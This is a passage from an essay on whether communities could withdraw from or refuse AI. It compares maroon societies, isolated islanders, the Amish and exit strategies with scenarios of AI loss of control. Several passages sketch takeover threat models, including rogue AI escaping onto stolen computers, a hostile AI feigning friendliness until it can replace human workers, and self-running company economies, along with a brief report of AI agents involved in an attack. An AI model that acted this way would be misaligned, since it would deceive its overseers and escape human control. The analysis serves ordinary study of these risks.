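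The Portuguese also tried making peace with Palmares. The historian Alida Metcalf, reviewing Silvia Lara's research, describes a 1678 agreement with the leader Gana Zumba, whom recent attacks had weakened. The governor promised Gana Zumba's followers freedom if they left the mountains for Cucaú, a village nearer the colonial settlements. Four hundred people went, but a few years later soldiers attacked the village and re-enslaved two hundred of them, although a royal decree had confirmed their freedom. Many in Brazil and Portugal had come to fear that slavery could not survive if people could win legal freedom by running away.

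Another leader, Zumbi, had refused to move and went on fighting. The Portuguese eventually brought in men from São Paulo, of mixed Portuguese and indigenous descent, who were used to fighting in forests. In two years they reduced Palmares to a single stronghold, which they besieged for 42 days. On the night of 5 February 1694, the defenders tried to break out. According to *Palmares* (Lyons, 2024), about 200 fell or jumped from a cliff, another 200 died fighting, and the Portuguese captured and sold more than 500. Zumbi died the following year. The Portuguese won because they had found soldiers for whom the forest was much less of an obstacle, not because they had a new weapon.

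The historian Marc Hertzman told Heckel (2024), in *History professor's book looks at Brazil's longest-lasting maroon society*, that people went on living and fighting in the area for decades. Runaways were still heading there in 1746. This fits Scott's point about scattered settlement, since an army can't besiege a handful of huts the way it can a fortified town. But people living in scattered huts could not have held off fourteen expeditions or made a king offer terms.

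In Jamaica, the Maroons, who were runaways and their descendants, won lasting terms from the British. About a thousand of them fought a much larger British force for roughly ten years from steep country in the west and east of the island. Cudjoe, who led the western group, signed a treaty in 1739, and the eastern group signed one in 1740. The British recognised their freedom, their land and their right to govern themselves. In return, the Maroons agreed to stop raiding plantations, to turn away new runaways and to help catch them. In 1760 they helped the British put down a large slave revolt, and a Maroon marksman shot its leader, Tacky.

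Two differences probably explain why these treaties outlasted the agreement at Cucaú. Cudjoe's people stayed in their mountains, so breaking the treaty would have meant another expensive war, whereas Gana Zumba's followers had given up their best protection as a condition of peace. The Jamaican treaties also made slavery more secure, while the Portuguese feared that the Cucaú agreement would undermine it. Maroon autonomy harmed people who tried to escape slavery after 1739, because Maroons hunted them. A community that made peace with a powerful AI might face similar terms, such as turning away refugees or reporting anyone who planned sabotage.

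This peace broke down in 1795, when the largest Maroon settlement, Trelawny Town, went to war with the British, who sent about 5,000 men against some 500 Maroons and runaways. The other Maroon towns stayed neutral or took the British side. The governor imported about a hundred hunting dogs from Cuba, and the prospect of being tracked through the hills helped persuade the fighters to surrender. A British general had promised that they could stay in Jamaica, but the governor deported nearly 600 people to Nova Scotia anyway, and most later went on to Sierra Leone. Accompong, a Maroon town that had helped the British, still has its own leaders and land, though Jamaica's government does not recognize it as sovereign.

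### How long Japan could keep its ports shut

Japan shut out stronger powers as a whole country, with an army and millions of people. Between 1633 and 1639, its military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, forbade their subjects to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries they saw as a political threat. Chinese and Dutch merchants still traded at Nagasaki under close supervision, and other trade passed through Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the far north.

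At first the policy was easy to enforce. When the Portuguese in Macau sent an embassy in 1640 to ask for their trade back, the shogunate executed 61 of its members, and Portugal could do nothing about it. Japan was far from Europe and had experienced soldiers and plenty of guns, which its craftsmen had learned to make within a few years of first seeing one in 1543.

Two centuries of peace then gave Japan's rulers little reason to improve their weapons, while European navies kept fighting one another and improving theirs. In 1808 a single British frigate sailed into Nagasaki harbour under a Dutch flag. Its crew took hostages from the Dutch trading post and left with the supplies they demanded. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near the capital, Edo, with four American warships, two of them steam-powered. Edo had about a million inhabitants and received much of its food by sea, so even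 a modest fleet could have starved it. Perry returned the next year with more ships, and Japan agreed to open two ports. Full commercial treaties followed in 1858.

Japan's location became valuable to the Americans through no action of its own, because American whalers had begun to work the North Pacific and steamships crossing to China needed somewhere to take on coal. A community that chose worthless land as a defence could also find that outsiders later wanted it. Japan stayed independent after 1853 largely by giving up its policy of isolation and building its own factories and warships, and people who had withdrawn from AI could do the same only by building AI again.

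### Two remote islands

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and for some three centuries nobody else could reach them. They followed a law against killing, which they traced to an ancestor called Nunuku. Men who quarrelled fought with sticks and stopped at first blood. The law suited a small population with nowhere else to go, and it seems to have worked well as long as everyone on the islands accepted it.

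A British ship found the islands in 1791. Sealers and whalers followed, bringing diseases, and Māori who sailed with them took home news of a place with plenty of food whose people did not fight. In November 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, made the captain of a European ship carry them there in two voyages. They had muskets. The Moriori held a council. Some younger men wanted to resist, but the elders insisted that Nunuku's law still bound them, and the council decided to offer peace and a share of the land. The newcomers attacked before the offer was made, killing about 300 people and enslaving the rest. By the elders' later count, more than 1,500 Moriori died between 1835 and 1863, and about 100 were left. Moriori descendants signed a settlement with the New Zealand government in 2020.

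The Moriori's pacifism can't have helped, but fighting might only have changed how they lost, because they had no guns and the invaders were armed veterans of a long series of wars. The invaders' own history is at least as relevant, since better-armed tribes had driven them from their homes in the north and they were looking for somewhere safe. If AI systems took over farmland, as they do in the scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, the first strangers to reach a remote community would probably be hungry people with nowhere else to go.

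The Sentinelese have fared better than the Moriori, with weapons much like those the Moriori gave up using on one another. Perhaps 50 to 200 of them live on North Sentinel, a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal. They usually shoot arrows at visitors. In 1880 a British officer carried off six of them, and the two adults soon died of disease. Indian anthropologists brought gifts from 1967 onwards and had a few friendly meetings in 1991, but the government ended the visits later in the decade. India now forbids anyone to land and patrols the surrounding waters. After the Sentinelese killed an American missionary in 2018, the police arrested people who had helped him get there and left his body on the island.

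North Sentinel Island remains isolated because India chooses not to conquer it. The islanders' arrows can drive off a fishing boat, but not India's helicopters and navy. India gives up little by leaving the island alone, since it has no natural harbour and little that anybody wants. The nearby Jarawa people had legal protection too, but their forest lay across the best route between the Andaman Islands' main towns, and India built a road through it in the 1970s. Measles broke out among the Jarawa soon after they began regular contact with outsiders in the late 1990s. The Supreme Court ordered part of the road closed in 2002, but traffic continued to use it.

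### Comparing the five cases

| Group | Cost of reaching it | Value of its land | Gap in weapons | Restraint by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmares | High, until the Portuguese hired forest fighters | Moderate, but the refuge itself threatened slavery | Moderate | A peace offer, soon broken |
| Jamaican Maroons | High | Low in the mountains | Moderate | Treaties, broken with one town |
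| Tokugawa Japan | High in 1640, much lower by 1853 | Low for trade routes at first, then high | Small at first, then large | Demands for ports and trade, without conquest |
| Moriori | Very high, until ships called regularly | High for displaced people | Large | None |
| Sentinelese | Low today | Low | Enormous | Strong, and backed by law |

The gap in weapons predicts little by itself. It is widest for the Sentinelese, the only group here that an outside power still leaves almost entirely alone. Being hard to reach did more to delay the outcome than to decide it, because groups usually became easier to reach in the end for reasons they could not control, such as the spread of whaling or the arrival of dogs from Cuba. Outside powers showed restraint longest where the land was worth least, so it is hard to know how much protection restraint or low land value gives alone. The Jarawa road suggests,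 though, that restraint weakens once it becomes inconvenient.

Five famous cases cannot settle much. In a review that a reader quoted on Understanding Society, the anthropologist Fredrik Barth complained that Scott skipped through brief comparisons from all over the world without setting them out systematically. Putting cases in a table makes them easier to compare, but the result still depends on which cases someone chose to include.

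A list of well-known communities makes escape look more successful than it was, because communities that survived tend to be better documented. The Maroons of Jamaica and Suriname survived, and their descendants can tell historians what happened from the inside. Colonial forces wiped out many Brazilian hideouts of about fifty people, most of which left little more than a line in a report. No one in Palmares left a written account, so historians depend on unreliable witnesses who were trying to destroy it. Heckel reports that several soldiers claimed to have killed Zumbi while he was still alive, probably to collect a reward.

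People who hid so well that no official found them would also be missing from the archives, which biases the evidence somewhat the other way. This might partly explain why Lieberman found so few records of flight to the hills. It can't be the whole explanation, because Burmese officials wrote detailed reports about people who moved without permission.

### The same cases with cheap surveillance and robots

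The friction of terrain came mostly from having to feed soldiers, porters and oxen. Robots would not need food, though mountains would still make it harder to supply them with power and spare parts. Drones and satellites could find a patch of cassava about as easily as a rice field, and could watch a hundred scattered hamlets with little more effort than one town.

Palmares would have fallen much sooner to an enemy like this. The British made peace with the Maroons because they were expensive to fight and good at catching runaways. Machines that could track a person through the hills would have removed both reasons, and the Maroons would have lost their bargain. Japan stayed closed for about two hundred years, until foreign weapons were far better than its own. AI systems that sped up weapons development could open a similar gap in a few years. Little would change for the Moriori, since one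 ship and some muskets were enough to defeat them. The Sentinelese could well survive, because they already live beside a state that could find and defeat them within hours but chooses not to. Better surveillance might even help India keep missionaries away from them.

Hills and distance would help most against limited rogue AI. Software that has escaped onto stolen computers has no army of robots, so a mountain village might be as hard for it to reach as it was for a Burmese king. A slow loss of control would be more like what happened in the same hills after 1945, when roads and new settlers arrived and the government sincerely described this as development.

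People who withdrew from an indifferent AI might have an advantage over those who fled the old kingdoms. Those kingdoms raided the hills mainly for captives, because they were short of workers and soldiers. An AI with enough robots would not need human workers or soldiers, so poor land that nobody could use might be safer than it has ever been. But an AI building machines and power stations would want the copper, uranium and dam sites that drew governments into the hills in the last century, so land with such resources would be in danger.

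Palmares is the closest of the five cases to a community facing hostile AI, because the Portuguese saw its mere existence as a threat. They kept attacking even after fourteen expeditions had failed. Each failure gave Palmares another year or two, because the Portuguese had to find money and men before they could try again. A hostile AI with cheap robots would not need to wait that long.

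## Can a community refuse a dominant technology and last?

For about a century, the Amish have refused to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid. They are a Christian group of Swiss and German origin who began settling in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. They have kept up this refusal without going into hiding or fighting anyone, and they live on ordinary roads beside neighbours who use the technologies they reject. They pay taxes and sell their goods to outsiders, so they have disengaged without seceding.

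By the simplest measure, population growth, refusing a dominant technology has worked very well for the Amish. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the North American Amish at 421,200 in June 2026, about 10,245 more than a year earlier. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. Hardly any outsiders join. In the past year the Amish founded 43 new settlements, and no existing one dissolved. The profile gives a doubling time of about 20 years. The growth rate since 2017 implies closer to 22 years, and last year's rate of 2.5% implies 28, though a single year's estimate may not mean much.

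A high retention rate doesn't prove that everyone who stays is content. Amish schooling usually ends at about fourteen, which leaves young people poorly qualified for most outside jobs, and leaving can mean losing touch with nearly everyone they know. Still, they are physically free to leave, and they can see how people outside the community live.

### How a congregation decides what to allow

Each Amish church district makes its own rules on technology, with no central authority deciding for all of them. There are 3,285 districts, each a congregation of 20 to 40 households. Each has an *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules on dress, work, machines and much else. A district's bishop and ministers are ordinary members, chosen partly by drawing lots.

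A new device usually arrives because someone buys one. Others copy the buyer unless people object, in which case the ministers discuss it, often with ministers from nearby districts, and may ask the owner to get rid of it. Twice a year, before communion, the congregation meets to review the *Ordnung*, and members say whether they still agree with it. A badly divided congregation postpones communion until it has settled the dispute. A member who keeps breaking a rule and won't back down can be excommunicated and then shunned, which means the others limit their dealings with that person.

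The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, took decades to settle how to treat the telephone. Some families had telephones at home in the early 1900s. Church leaders turned against home telephones around 1910, after trouble that included gossip over shared lines, as Diane Zimmerman Umble recounts in *Holding the Line* (1996). The ban was one of several issues in a split in which roughly a fifth of the members left for a more permissive church.

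Those who stayed still needed to call a doctor or the fire brigade, so they borrowed their neighbours' telephones. In the 1930s some families asked for a telephone they could share, and the ministers let them put it in a small hut away from the houses. These huts spread over the following decades. Many districts later allowed telephones in barns and workshops too, but still not in the home.

The telephone hut keeps most of the phone's usefulness while avoiding most of what the church feared. A farmer can call the vet from it, but it won't interrupt supper, and few people will stand in an unheated hut for an hour to gossip. Many districts limit electricity in a similar way. They allow batteries, solar panels or diesel generators but forbid a connection to the public grid, because a house with mains sockets can easily fill up with televisions and computers.

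A congregation could treat AI the same way, perhaps by letting members consult an accountant who uses it while keeping it out of homes and schools. But the *Ordnung* works partly because neighbours can see who is breaking it. Smartphones, which are easier to hide than cars, have already given Amish churches a lot of trouble. AI is even harder to spot, because it can be added to an ordering system that a workshop has used for years, without anyone in the congregation having chosen it.

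### What the Amish get from outside

Farming no longer supports most Amish households. Many live by carpentry, building work and shops, and sell largely to people who are not Amish. They won't own cars, but they pay neighbours for rides. They have babies at home or in birth centres but go to ordinary hospitals for surgery. Church funds help pay the hospital bills because most Amish people don't buy insurance.

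The Amish are pacifists, so they also depend on other people's police. In October 2006 a gunman took over an Amish schoolhouse at Nickel Mines, Pennsylvania. The teacher ran to a nearby farm, where someone telephoned for help, and state troopers arrived within minutes. The gunman shot ten girls, and five died. In everyday life, the Amish hold their land by the same deeds as everyone else, and county offices and courts would enforce those deeds against anyone who tried to push them off.

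They also need the state's permission to be different. In the 1950s the United States extended Social Security, its public pension scheme, to self-employed farmers. Many Amish refused to pay because they believe the church should look after its own old people. In 1961 tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer, while he was ploughing. Newspapers took his side, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of religious groups like his. An Amish carpenter who was an employer sought the same exemption, but the Supreme Court turned him down in 1982. Congress later passed another law that let Amish employers and their Amish workers opt out.

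The best-known exemption came from *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to stay in school until sixteen, and it fined three fathers $5 each for not sending their children beyond the eighth grade. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It accepted that high school would draw teenagers away from the church at the age when they had to learn Amish life, and it thought the state would gain little from an extra year or two of classes. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children for their views. A committee of sympathetic outsiders, led by a Lutheran minister, organised the fathers' defence because the Amish generally avoid lawsuits.

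Neither exemption would be much use to most people who want to refuse AI. The 1965 law covers only religious groups that have existed continuously since the end of 1950 and support their own dependent members. In *Yoder* the Court relied on three centuries of Amish history and said that a personal philosophy would not have been enough. Its example was Henry David Thoreau, who went to live by Walden Pond because he rejected the values of his time. The same reasoning would exclude someone who avoids AI out of concern for privacy or jobs.

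The Amish therefore run much of their own lives inside a state that protects them and has agreed to exempt them from some of its requirements. They have replaced several outside institutions with their own, including schools and old-age support, but have never tried to replace the courts or the hospitals.

### Why some communes lasted longer than others

The Amish are an unusually successful case. Hundreds of smaller groups tried living apart in the nineteenth-century United States, and most failed quickly. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 of them, 88 religious and 112 secular, in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000). Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6% of the secular ones. That is equivalent to losing about 5% of the remaining religious communes and 13% of the remaining secular ones each year.

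Sosis suspected that costly rules explained the difference. A commune that shares its food and income attracts people who want to eat without working. If joining means giving up alcohol, meat, jewellery or contact with family, people who aren't serious will mostly stay away, and those who join have better reason to trust one another. Biologists and anthropologists call this costly signalling.

Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested the idea in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* by collecting the rules and rituals of 83 of these communes. The religious communes made more than twice as many demands of their members as the secular ones. Among religious communes, those with more demands tended to last longer. Among secular communes, extra demands made no clear difference to how long they lasted, which the theory did not predict. One possible reason is that people will accept an arbitrary rule if they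 think it comes from God, but dispute it if they know other people wrote it.

The correlation could partly run the other way, since communes that last longer have more time to accumulate rules and leave records of them. Modern evidence also counts against crediting religion. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) checked which of 454 American communes listed in a 1995 directory still existed in 2000. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival once other differences were controlled for. Communes were more likely to survive if they had more members, had already lasted longer, or owned their land outright. Without ownership, a commune can lose its land if a landlord raises the rent or sells, or if the one member who owns the farm falls out with the others.

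The two results conflict less than they seem to. The directory leaves out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the strictest and longest-lived religious communities, and it lists only groups that let members leave. Bader and colleagues also cite an estimate that 700 other communes declined to be listed. Five years is also a short period, over which a moderately devout group and a vegetarian house-share might be equally likely to survive.

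The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge's explanation of the older pattern may be the more useful part for people thinking of giving up AI. Members of a secular commune expect a better life here and now, so they leave if it compares badly with life outside, whereas members of a religious one expect their main reward after death, which no improvement in the neighbours' living standards can disprove. If outside services kept improving during a slow loss of control, a community that had promised its members a more pleasant life would find the promise harder to keep each year. The comparison would be less of a threat to a community that had taught its members that AI was wrong and that they had a duty to refuse it.

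Affection also helps a community last. In the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki's research on communes, the best single predictor of whether someone left was how many fellow members said they loved that person.

### Could the Amish outlast everyone else?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) may eventually inherit the world. Birth rates in most rich societies are too low to replace the population, and Hanson regards this as a sign of cultural drift. In the past, cultures with harmful habits tended to lose wars or starve, but peace and wealth have removed most of that pressure, so bad habits can now spread for generations. As *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises the forecast, population falls, innovation stops within 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of these groups repopulate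 the earth over several centuries. Hanson isn't pleased about this, and in remarks that *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* quotes, he says humanity would survive but lose much of its liberality and much of what it has made.

If the Amish population doubled every 20 years, it would reach about 13 million in a century and match today's U.S. population in about 190 years. At last year's growth rate, matching the U.S. population would take about 270 years.

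The main objection is that the Amish can't keep growing and still live as they do now. A few hundred thousand people can live by selling furniture to a much larger society that also supplies their surgeons and police. If the Amish became a large part of the population, there would be fewer outsiders to do those jobs, and some Amish would have to go to medical school, or become police and break their rule against using force. Farmland would also run short, and land prices already push many Amish into other work.

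The wider society may stop tolerating such a community sooner. When Israel was founded in 1948, its government excused about 400 Haredi students from military service, which barely affected the army. By 2024 there were more than 60,000 eligible young Haredi men, the country was at war, and the exemption had come to look unfair because the group had grown so much. That year the Supreme Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for continuing it.

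AI also complicates the forecast. Hanson expects innovation to stop because there will be too few people to keep it going, but with AI systems doing research, innovation would no longer depend on the number of people. Even if Hanson is right about birth rates, a slow loss of control could be complete in a small fraction of the time the Amish would need to become a majority.

### The refusers of 2026

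People who refuse AI in 2026 are mostly individuals who share a dislike but don't yet have a community. According to NPR's *Get with the times* (2026), Luddite clubs are spreading on American campuses among students who grew up with smartphones and now avoid them. The clubs are named after the English machine-breakers of 1811–1812. The Wall Street Journal called 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer" (cited in Stening, *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, 2026).

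The most visible event was the Summer of Ludd, a week of free events in New York around the Fourth of July. The anonymous organisers used no website or social media, so people heard about it from posters, paper guides in bookshops and a telephone line that listed the day's programme. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* describes about a hundred people in homemade gnome hats marching through Manhattan to put OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on trial. They found the defendants guilty and stamped on a giant cardboard smartphone. The week also included phone-free dances and lessons in flirting without an app. Speaking to journalists through a puppet made of rubbish, the organisers said they wanted to build "alternative social infrastructure" so that people would no longer need big technology companies.

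Avoiding those companies entirely proved difficult even for a week. A reporter for The Free Press had to register online for the festival's Luddite Conference and arrived to find people in the lobby looking at their phones. Turnout was also small. Quartz counted about 40 people in Washington Square Park when Dan Fox, who works for a company that sells basic phones, launched a presidential campaign without using one.

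Public libraries have taken a more practical approach. In October, Stillman (2026) reported in *My Tiny Hometown Library Put on a 'Bye Bye AI' Event* that the library's workshop in Chatham, New York, drew far more attention online than anything in the town usually does. In November, the public library in Eugene, Oregon, held its own session on opting out of AI, according to Heffron (2026) in *Eugene library holds workshop to educate public on how to opt out*. The Library Freedom Project (2026), which promotes privacy in libraries, supplies handouts on removing AI from web searches and avoiding it in everyday devices.

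Hannah Cyrus, a reference librarian in Bangor, Maine, teaches other librarians how to help people refuse AI. The publicity for her September webinar, Niche Academy's *Refusal as Instruction* (2026), blames "forced adoption by design", meaning that companies add AI to products people already use and leave users to work out how to turn it off. McElroy argues in *Media quiteracy and the role of AI refusal in information literacy programs* that libraries that teach people to use AI tools should also teach them how to avoid using them.

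The festival and the workshops are easy to join because they require little commitment. By Sosis's reasoning, that also makes them a poor test of who would stay if refusal became difficult. Gnomes don't have to answer to one another for using a chatbot afterwards. The organisers may not mind, since they are trying to change a culture rather than found a colony. But the movement has so far tested only whether people enjoy a week without phones, which leaves open whether they could live without AI for decades.

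### What a refuser can and cannot avoid

A determined person can avoid most personal use of AI. They can turn off the assistant on their phone, choose a search engine without AI summaries, write their own letters and ask friends to do the same. Even this takes some knowledge of where AI is used. Hargadon (2026), in *10 Ways to Avoid AI*, notes that shops and streaming services have used AI to choose what people see since the 2010s, long before chatbots, and that almost anything labelled "recommendations" probably depends on it.

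People who don't use AI can still be affected by other people's use of it. A bank runs every customer's payments through software that looks for fraud, and may use a model to decide who gets a loan. An employer may use software to rank job applications before a person reads any of them. A grid operator can use AI to forecast demand, and households that have never used a chatbot get the same electricity. Most of these customers and applicants have no setting they can change to avoid it.

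Governments can do the most harm this way, because people can't switch to a competitor. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that were often ruinous. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Parents could have avoided the model only by giving up the benefit. European data protection law now lets people ask for a human to review some fully automated decisions. That helps with individual mistakes, but the person is still subject to the system.

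Groups can avoid more than individuals can. An algorithm that calculates Social Security pensions doesn't affect most Amish people, because they neither pay into the system nor draw from it. An Amish carpenter who works for a cousin doesn't have to submit a job application that software could rank. Libraries can do some of this on a smaller scale, and the Library Freedom Project gives them a list of questions to ask software vendors. In each case an institution does what one customer can't, by providing a substitute or buying from someone else. Where nobody has built a substitute, as with courts and major surgery, the Amish are almost as exposed to these systems as their neighbours.

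Refusing a technology also gets harder as more people adopt it. A bank will keep a branch open if a whole town wants to speak to a person, but probably not if only three customers do. The Amish can live without cars partly because their neighbours own them and will drive for a fee. People who refuse AI could similarly pay an accountant or a doctor who uses it, and many probably will. That protects their habits and their children's upbringing, but they still depend on AI indirectly.

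### How far Amish protection would stretch

In a limited rogue AI emergency, an Amish settlement would have the same advantage as any other community that can feed itself during a power outage. That advantage would not last indefinitely. Amish dairies, for example, often cool their milk with diesel engines, and refineries need electricity to make diesel.

The Amish would have almost no defence against hostile AI. They refuse to fight, and anyone can find them. Researchers at Elizabethtown College count them using almanacs, newsletters and published settlement directories.

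An AI that is indifferent to how the Amish live might still compete with them for land. Their growing population has to keep buying it, so they would soon be bidding against AI systems or occupying land those systems could use.

The Amish example is most encouraging for slow loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will stop mattering to institutions that no longer need them, and the Amish have kept several of their institutions small enough to need everyone. A district that runs its own school and supports its own widows still makes its own decisions about education and welfare. But when tax agents took Valentine Byler's horses, voters and newspaper readers objected, and members of Congress had to answer to them. If elections and public anger no longer influenced the government, the Amish could keep every rule in the *Ordnung* and still lose the exemptions that let them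 live by it.

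## Does leaving give people bargaining power?

The Amish won their exemptions from a government that was still accountable to voters. People without such a government have sometimes got what they wanted by leaving, or threatening to leave, because someone powerful could not manage without them. This can work even if they don't go far, as long as their absence hurts those they leave behind.

### Exit and voice

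The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, school or government gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice.

Hirschman began with a puzzle about Nigeria's railways. They were losing business to lorries even on 800-mile routes, where trains should have had the advantage, yet they did not improve. The government covered their losses, so losing customers did them little harm. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones who would otherwise have complained the most.

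Leaving puts pressure on an institution to improve when the institution loses something it needs and still has time to recover. If it can spare the people who leave, their departure may only rid it of critics. The parents who care most about a failing state school are often the first to pay for a private one, which leaves fewer parents to fight for improvements. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

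Exit and voice can also reinforce each other, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. Loyal people stay long enough to complain, and it is more alarming when they finally threaten to leave.

Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 to explain the fall of East Germany. Nearly three million people had left for the West by 1961. The government built the Berlin Wall that year because it was losing doctors, engineers and workers it could not replace. It later expelled some dissidents and let West Germany buy others out of prison, which kept the opposition weak. In 1989, tens of thousands left through Hungary within weeks. Seeing them leave helped bring crowds onto the streets of Leipzig, where some chanted that they were staying.

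The Berlin Wall was evidence that East Germans had bargaining power, because the government needed the doctors and engineers who were leaving. It would have had much less reason to build the wall if machines could have replaced them. During a slow loss of control over AI, people might find it very easy to leave, which would suggest that they had little bargaining power left.

### The plebeians' walkout

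The classic example of a successful withdrawal is the first secession of the plebeians, Rome's ordinary citizens, which tradition dates to 494 BC. The Roman historian Livy describes it as a dispute over debt. Plebeians who went to war fell behind on their farms, borrowed money, and could end up in a creditor's private prison. An old centurion showed a crowd his battle scars and the whip marks on his back. The Senate kept delaying reform. When it ordered the legions on another campaign, the soldiers instead marched to the Sacred Mount, a hill about three miles from the city. They built a camp, took only the food they needed and attacked nobody.

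The patricians, Rome's hereditary upper class, feared that a foreign enemy would attack while the army was camped on a hill. They sent Menenius Agrippa, who told the plebeian soldiers a fable in which the limbs of a body resent the idle belly and refuse to feed it, until the whole body wastes away. The plebeians returned after winning the right to elect tribunes, officers who could protect them against magistrates and whom nobody could lawfully harm.

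Later writers may have invented much of this. Livy wrote more than 450 years afterwards, and even the first Roman historian lived nearly three centuries after the event. Livy admits that his sources disagreed about which hill the plebeians chose and how many tribunes they elected. The tribunate certainly existed, but some modern historians suspect that Roman writers modelled the first secession on later ones. The evidence is better for a walkout in about 287 BC, which ended with a law that made the plebeian assembly's decisions binding on every citizen.

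If the story is broadly right, the plebeians did not want to live on the Sacred Mount and would have struggled to feed themselves there for a year. Their bargaining power came from offering to return, so their secession was closer to a strike than to founding a colony. The patricians could not force them back because the plebeians were the army. Menenius's fable of the belly and the limbs works only because the belly cannot replace the limbs.

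### When soldiers and officials stop obeying

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to that result. By this measure, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

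Their explanation starts with the size of the campaigns. More people will join a strike than a guerrilla band, so nonviolent campaigns were on average about four times as large as violent ones and drew on more parts of society. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and a large, varied crowd is likely to include people those soldiers and officials know. When the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević refused to accept an election defeat in October 2000, the miners who dug the coal for about half the country's electricity went on strike. The police sent to break the strike mostly stood aside. Days later, police in Belgrade ignored orders to fire on a crowd. Chenoweth has quoted one officer who said he knew his children were in it.

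The comparison leaves out campaigns that collapsed before reaching 1,000 people, and it could be skewed if organisers choose nonviolence where they already expect the police to waver. Success has also become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones. One likely reason for the decline is that recent movements have relied more on demonstrations and less on strikes, which put more pressure on a ruler. In the 2011 data, none of the few nonviolent campaigns for secession succeeded, and only about a tenth of the violent ones did, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to found a separate community.

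Human police may refuse to attack a crowd that includes their own children, and automated policing would remove that obstacle. A human ruler with robot police would still need engineers to maintain them, but perhaps only a few hundred, whom the ruler could pay well and watch closely. Machines might sometimes refuse orders too. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face in July, but the attack went ahead without them. If an AI were giving the orders and could maintain the machines itself, it would not need the engineers either.

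### Losing trade leverage

Andrew Critch and David Krueger make an economic version of this argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They imagine companies that run themselves. People set up the first ones to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Later ones take on mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply raw materials to the rest. If some group of these companies can keep itself going and grow without people, humanity loses what they call its "trade leverage" over the companies.

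The companies' waste and use of resources would then endanger people unless the companies agreed, for reasons unrelated to what humans produce, to support them or at least leave them a habitable environment. Critch and Krueger describe this as a possibility, not a forecast, and credit Alan Turing with making the same argument in 1951.

An economy has to automate a great deal before people lose this leverage completely. If machines did 99% of the work but still needed people to repair the power lines, those people could demand almost anything. But they might bargain only for themselves, as the Jamaican Maroons did when they secured their own freedom and agreed to catch other runaways. Critch and Krueger also point out that no particular person or company need be in charge of a machine economy. Unlike the plebeians, who could negotiate with the Senate, people who withdrew from such an economy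 might have no one to negotiate with.

In a limited rogue AI emergency, people still run nearly everything, so power-station engineers have plenty of leverage over their governments. They may also be able to cut off the rogue system's electricity, though they can't bargain with it in the same way. An AI that was indifferent to people and could run its own economy would lose nothing if they left, and might gain the land they lived on.

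Human miners and builders could cripple a hostile AI by refusing to work while it still needed them, so it would have good reason to seem friendly until it could replace them. If it did, people would see little reason to use their leverage before they lost it.

### What people still hold

AI still depends on a great deal of human work in 2026. In September, about 14,000 security guards at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorised a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for contractors, and their complaint was about unfair labour practices. A company could probably go on training models without guards, but it would have more trouble without electricians or the technicians who run chip factories. Data centres are also large, hard to move and use a lot of power,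 and some American towns have already refused to host them.

Ownership matters more as wages become a smaller part of income, because stocks and land pay their owners whether or not anybody needs the owners' work. But ownership lasts only while someone enforces it, and Tegmark had this doubt about the human-only zones.

Someone with legal authority can stop a company even if it no longer needs its workers or customers. This autumn Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would let the federal government halt training only with an order obtained by the Commerce Secretary from a single court in Washington. Each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, objected that the draft also seemed meant to stop states from halting a dangerous model. The leaked wording, however, left states that power. After a public outcry, Anthropic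 promised to rewrite some of the limits on states, but it had not said that they would keep the power to halt training.

Votes may give people more bargaining power than they did a year ago. In a David Shor poll quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI gained as much prominence among voters in one week of September as in the whole previous year. But it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, so politicians can safely disappoint voters on it.

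### Countries without frontier AI

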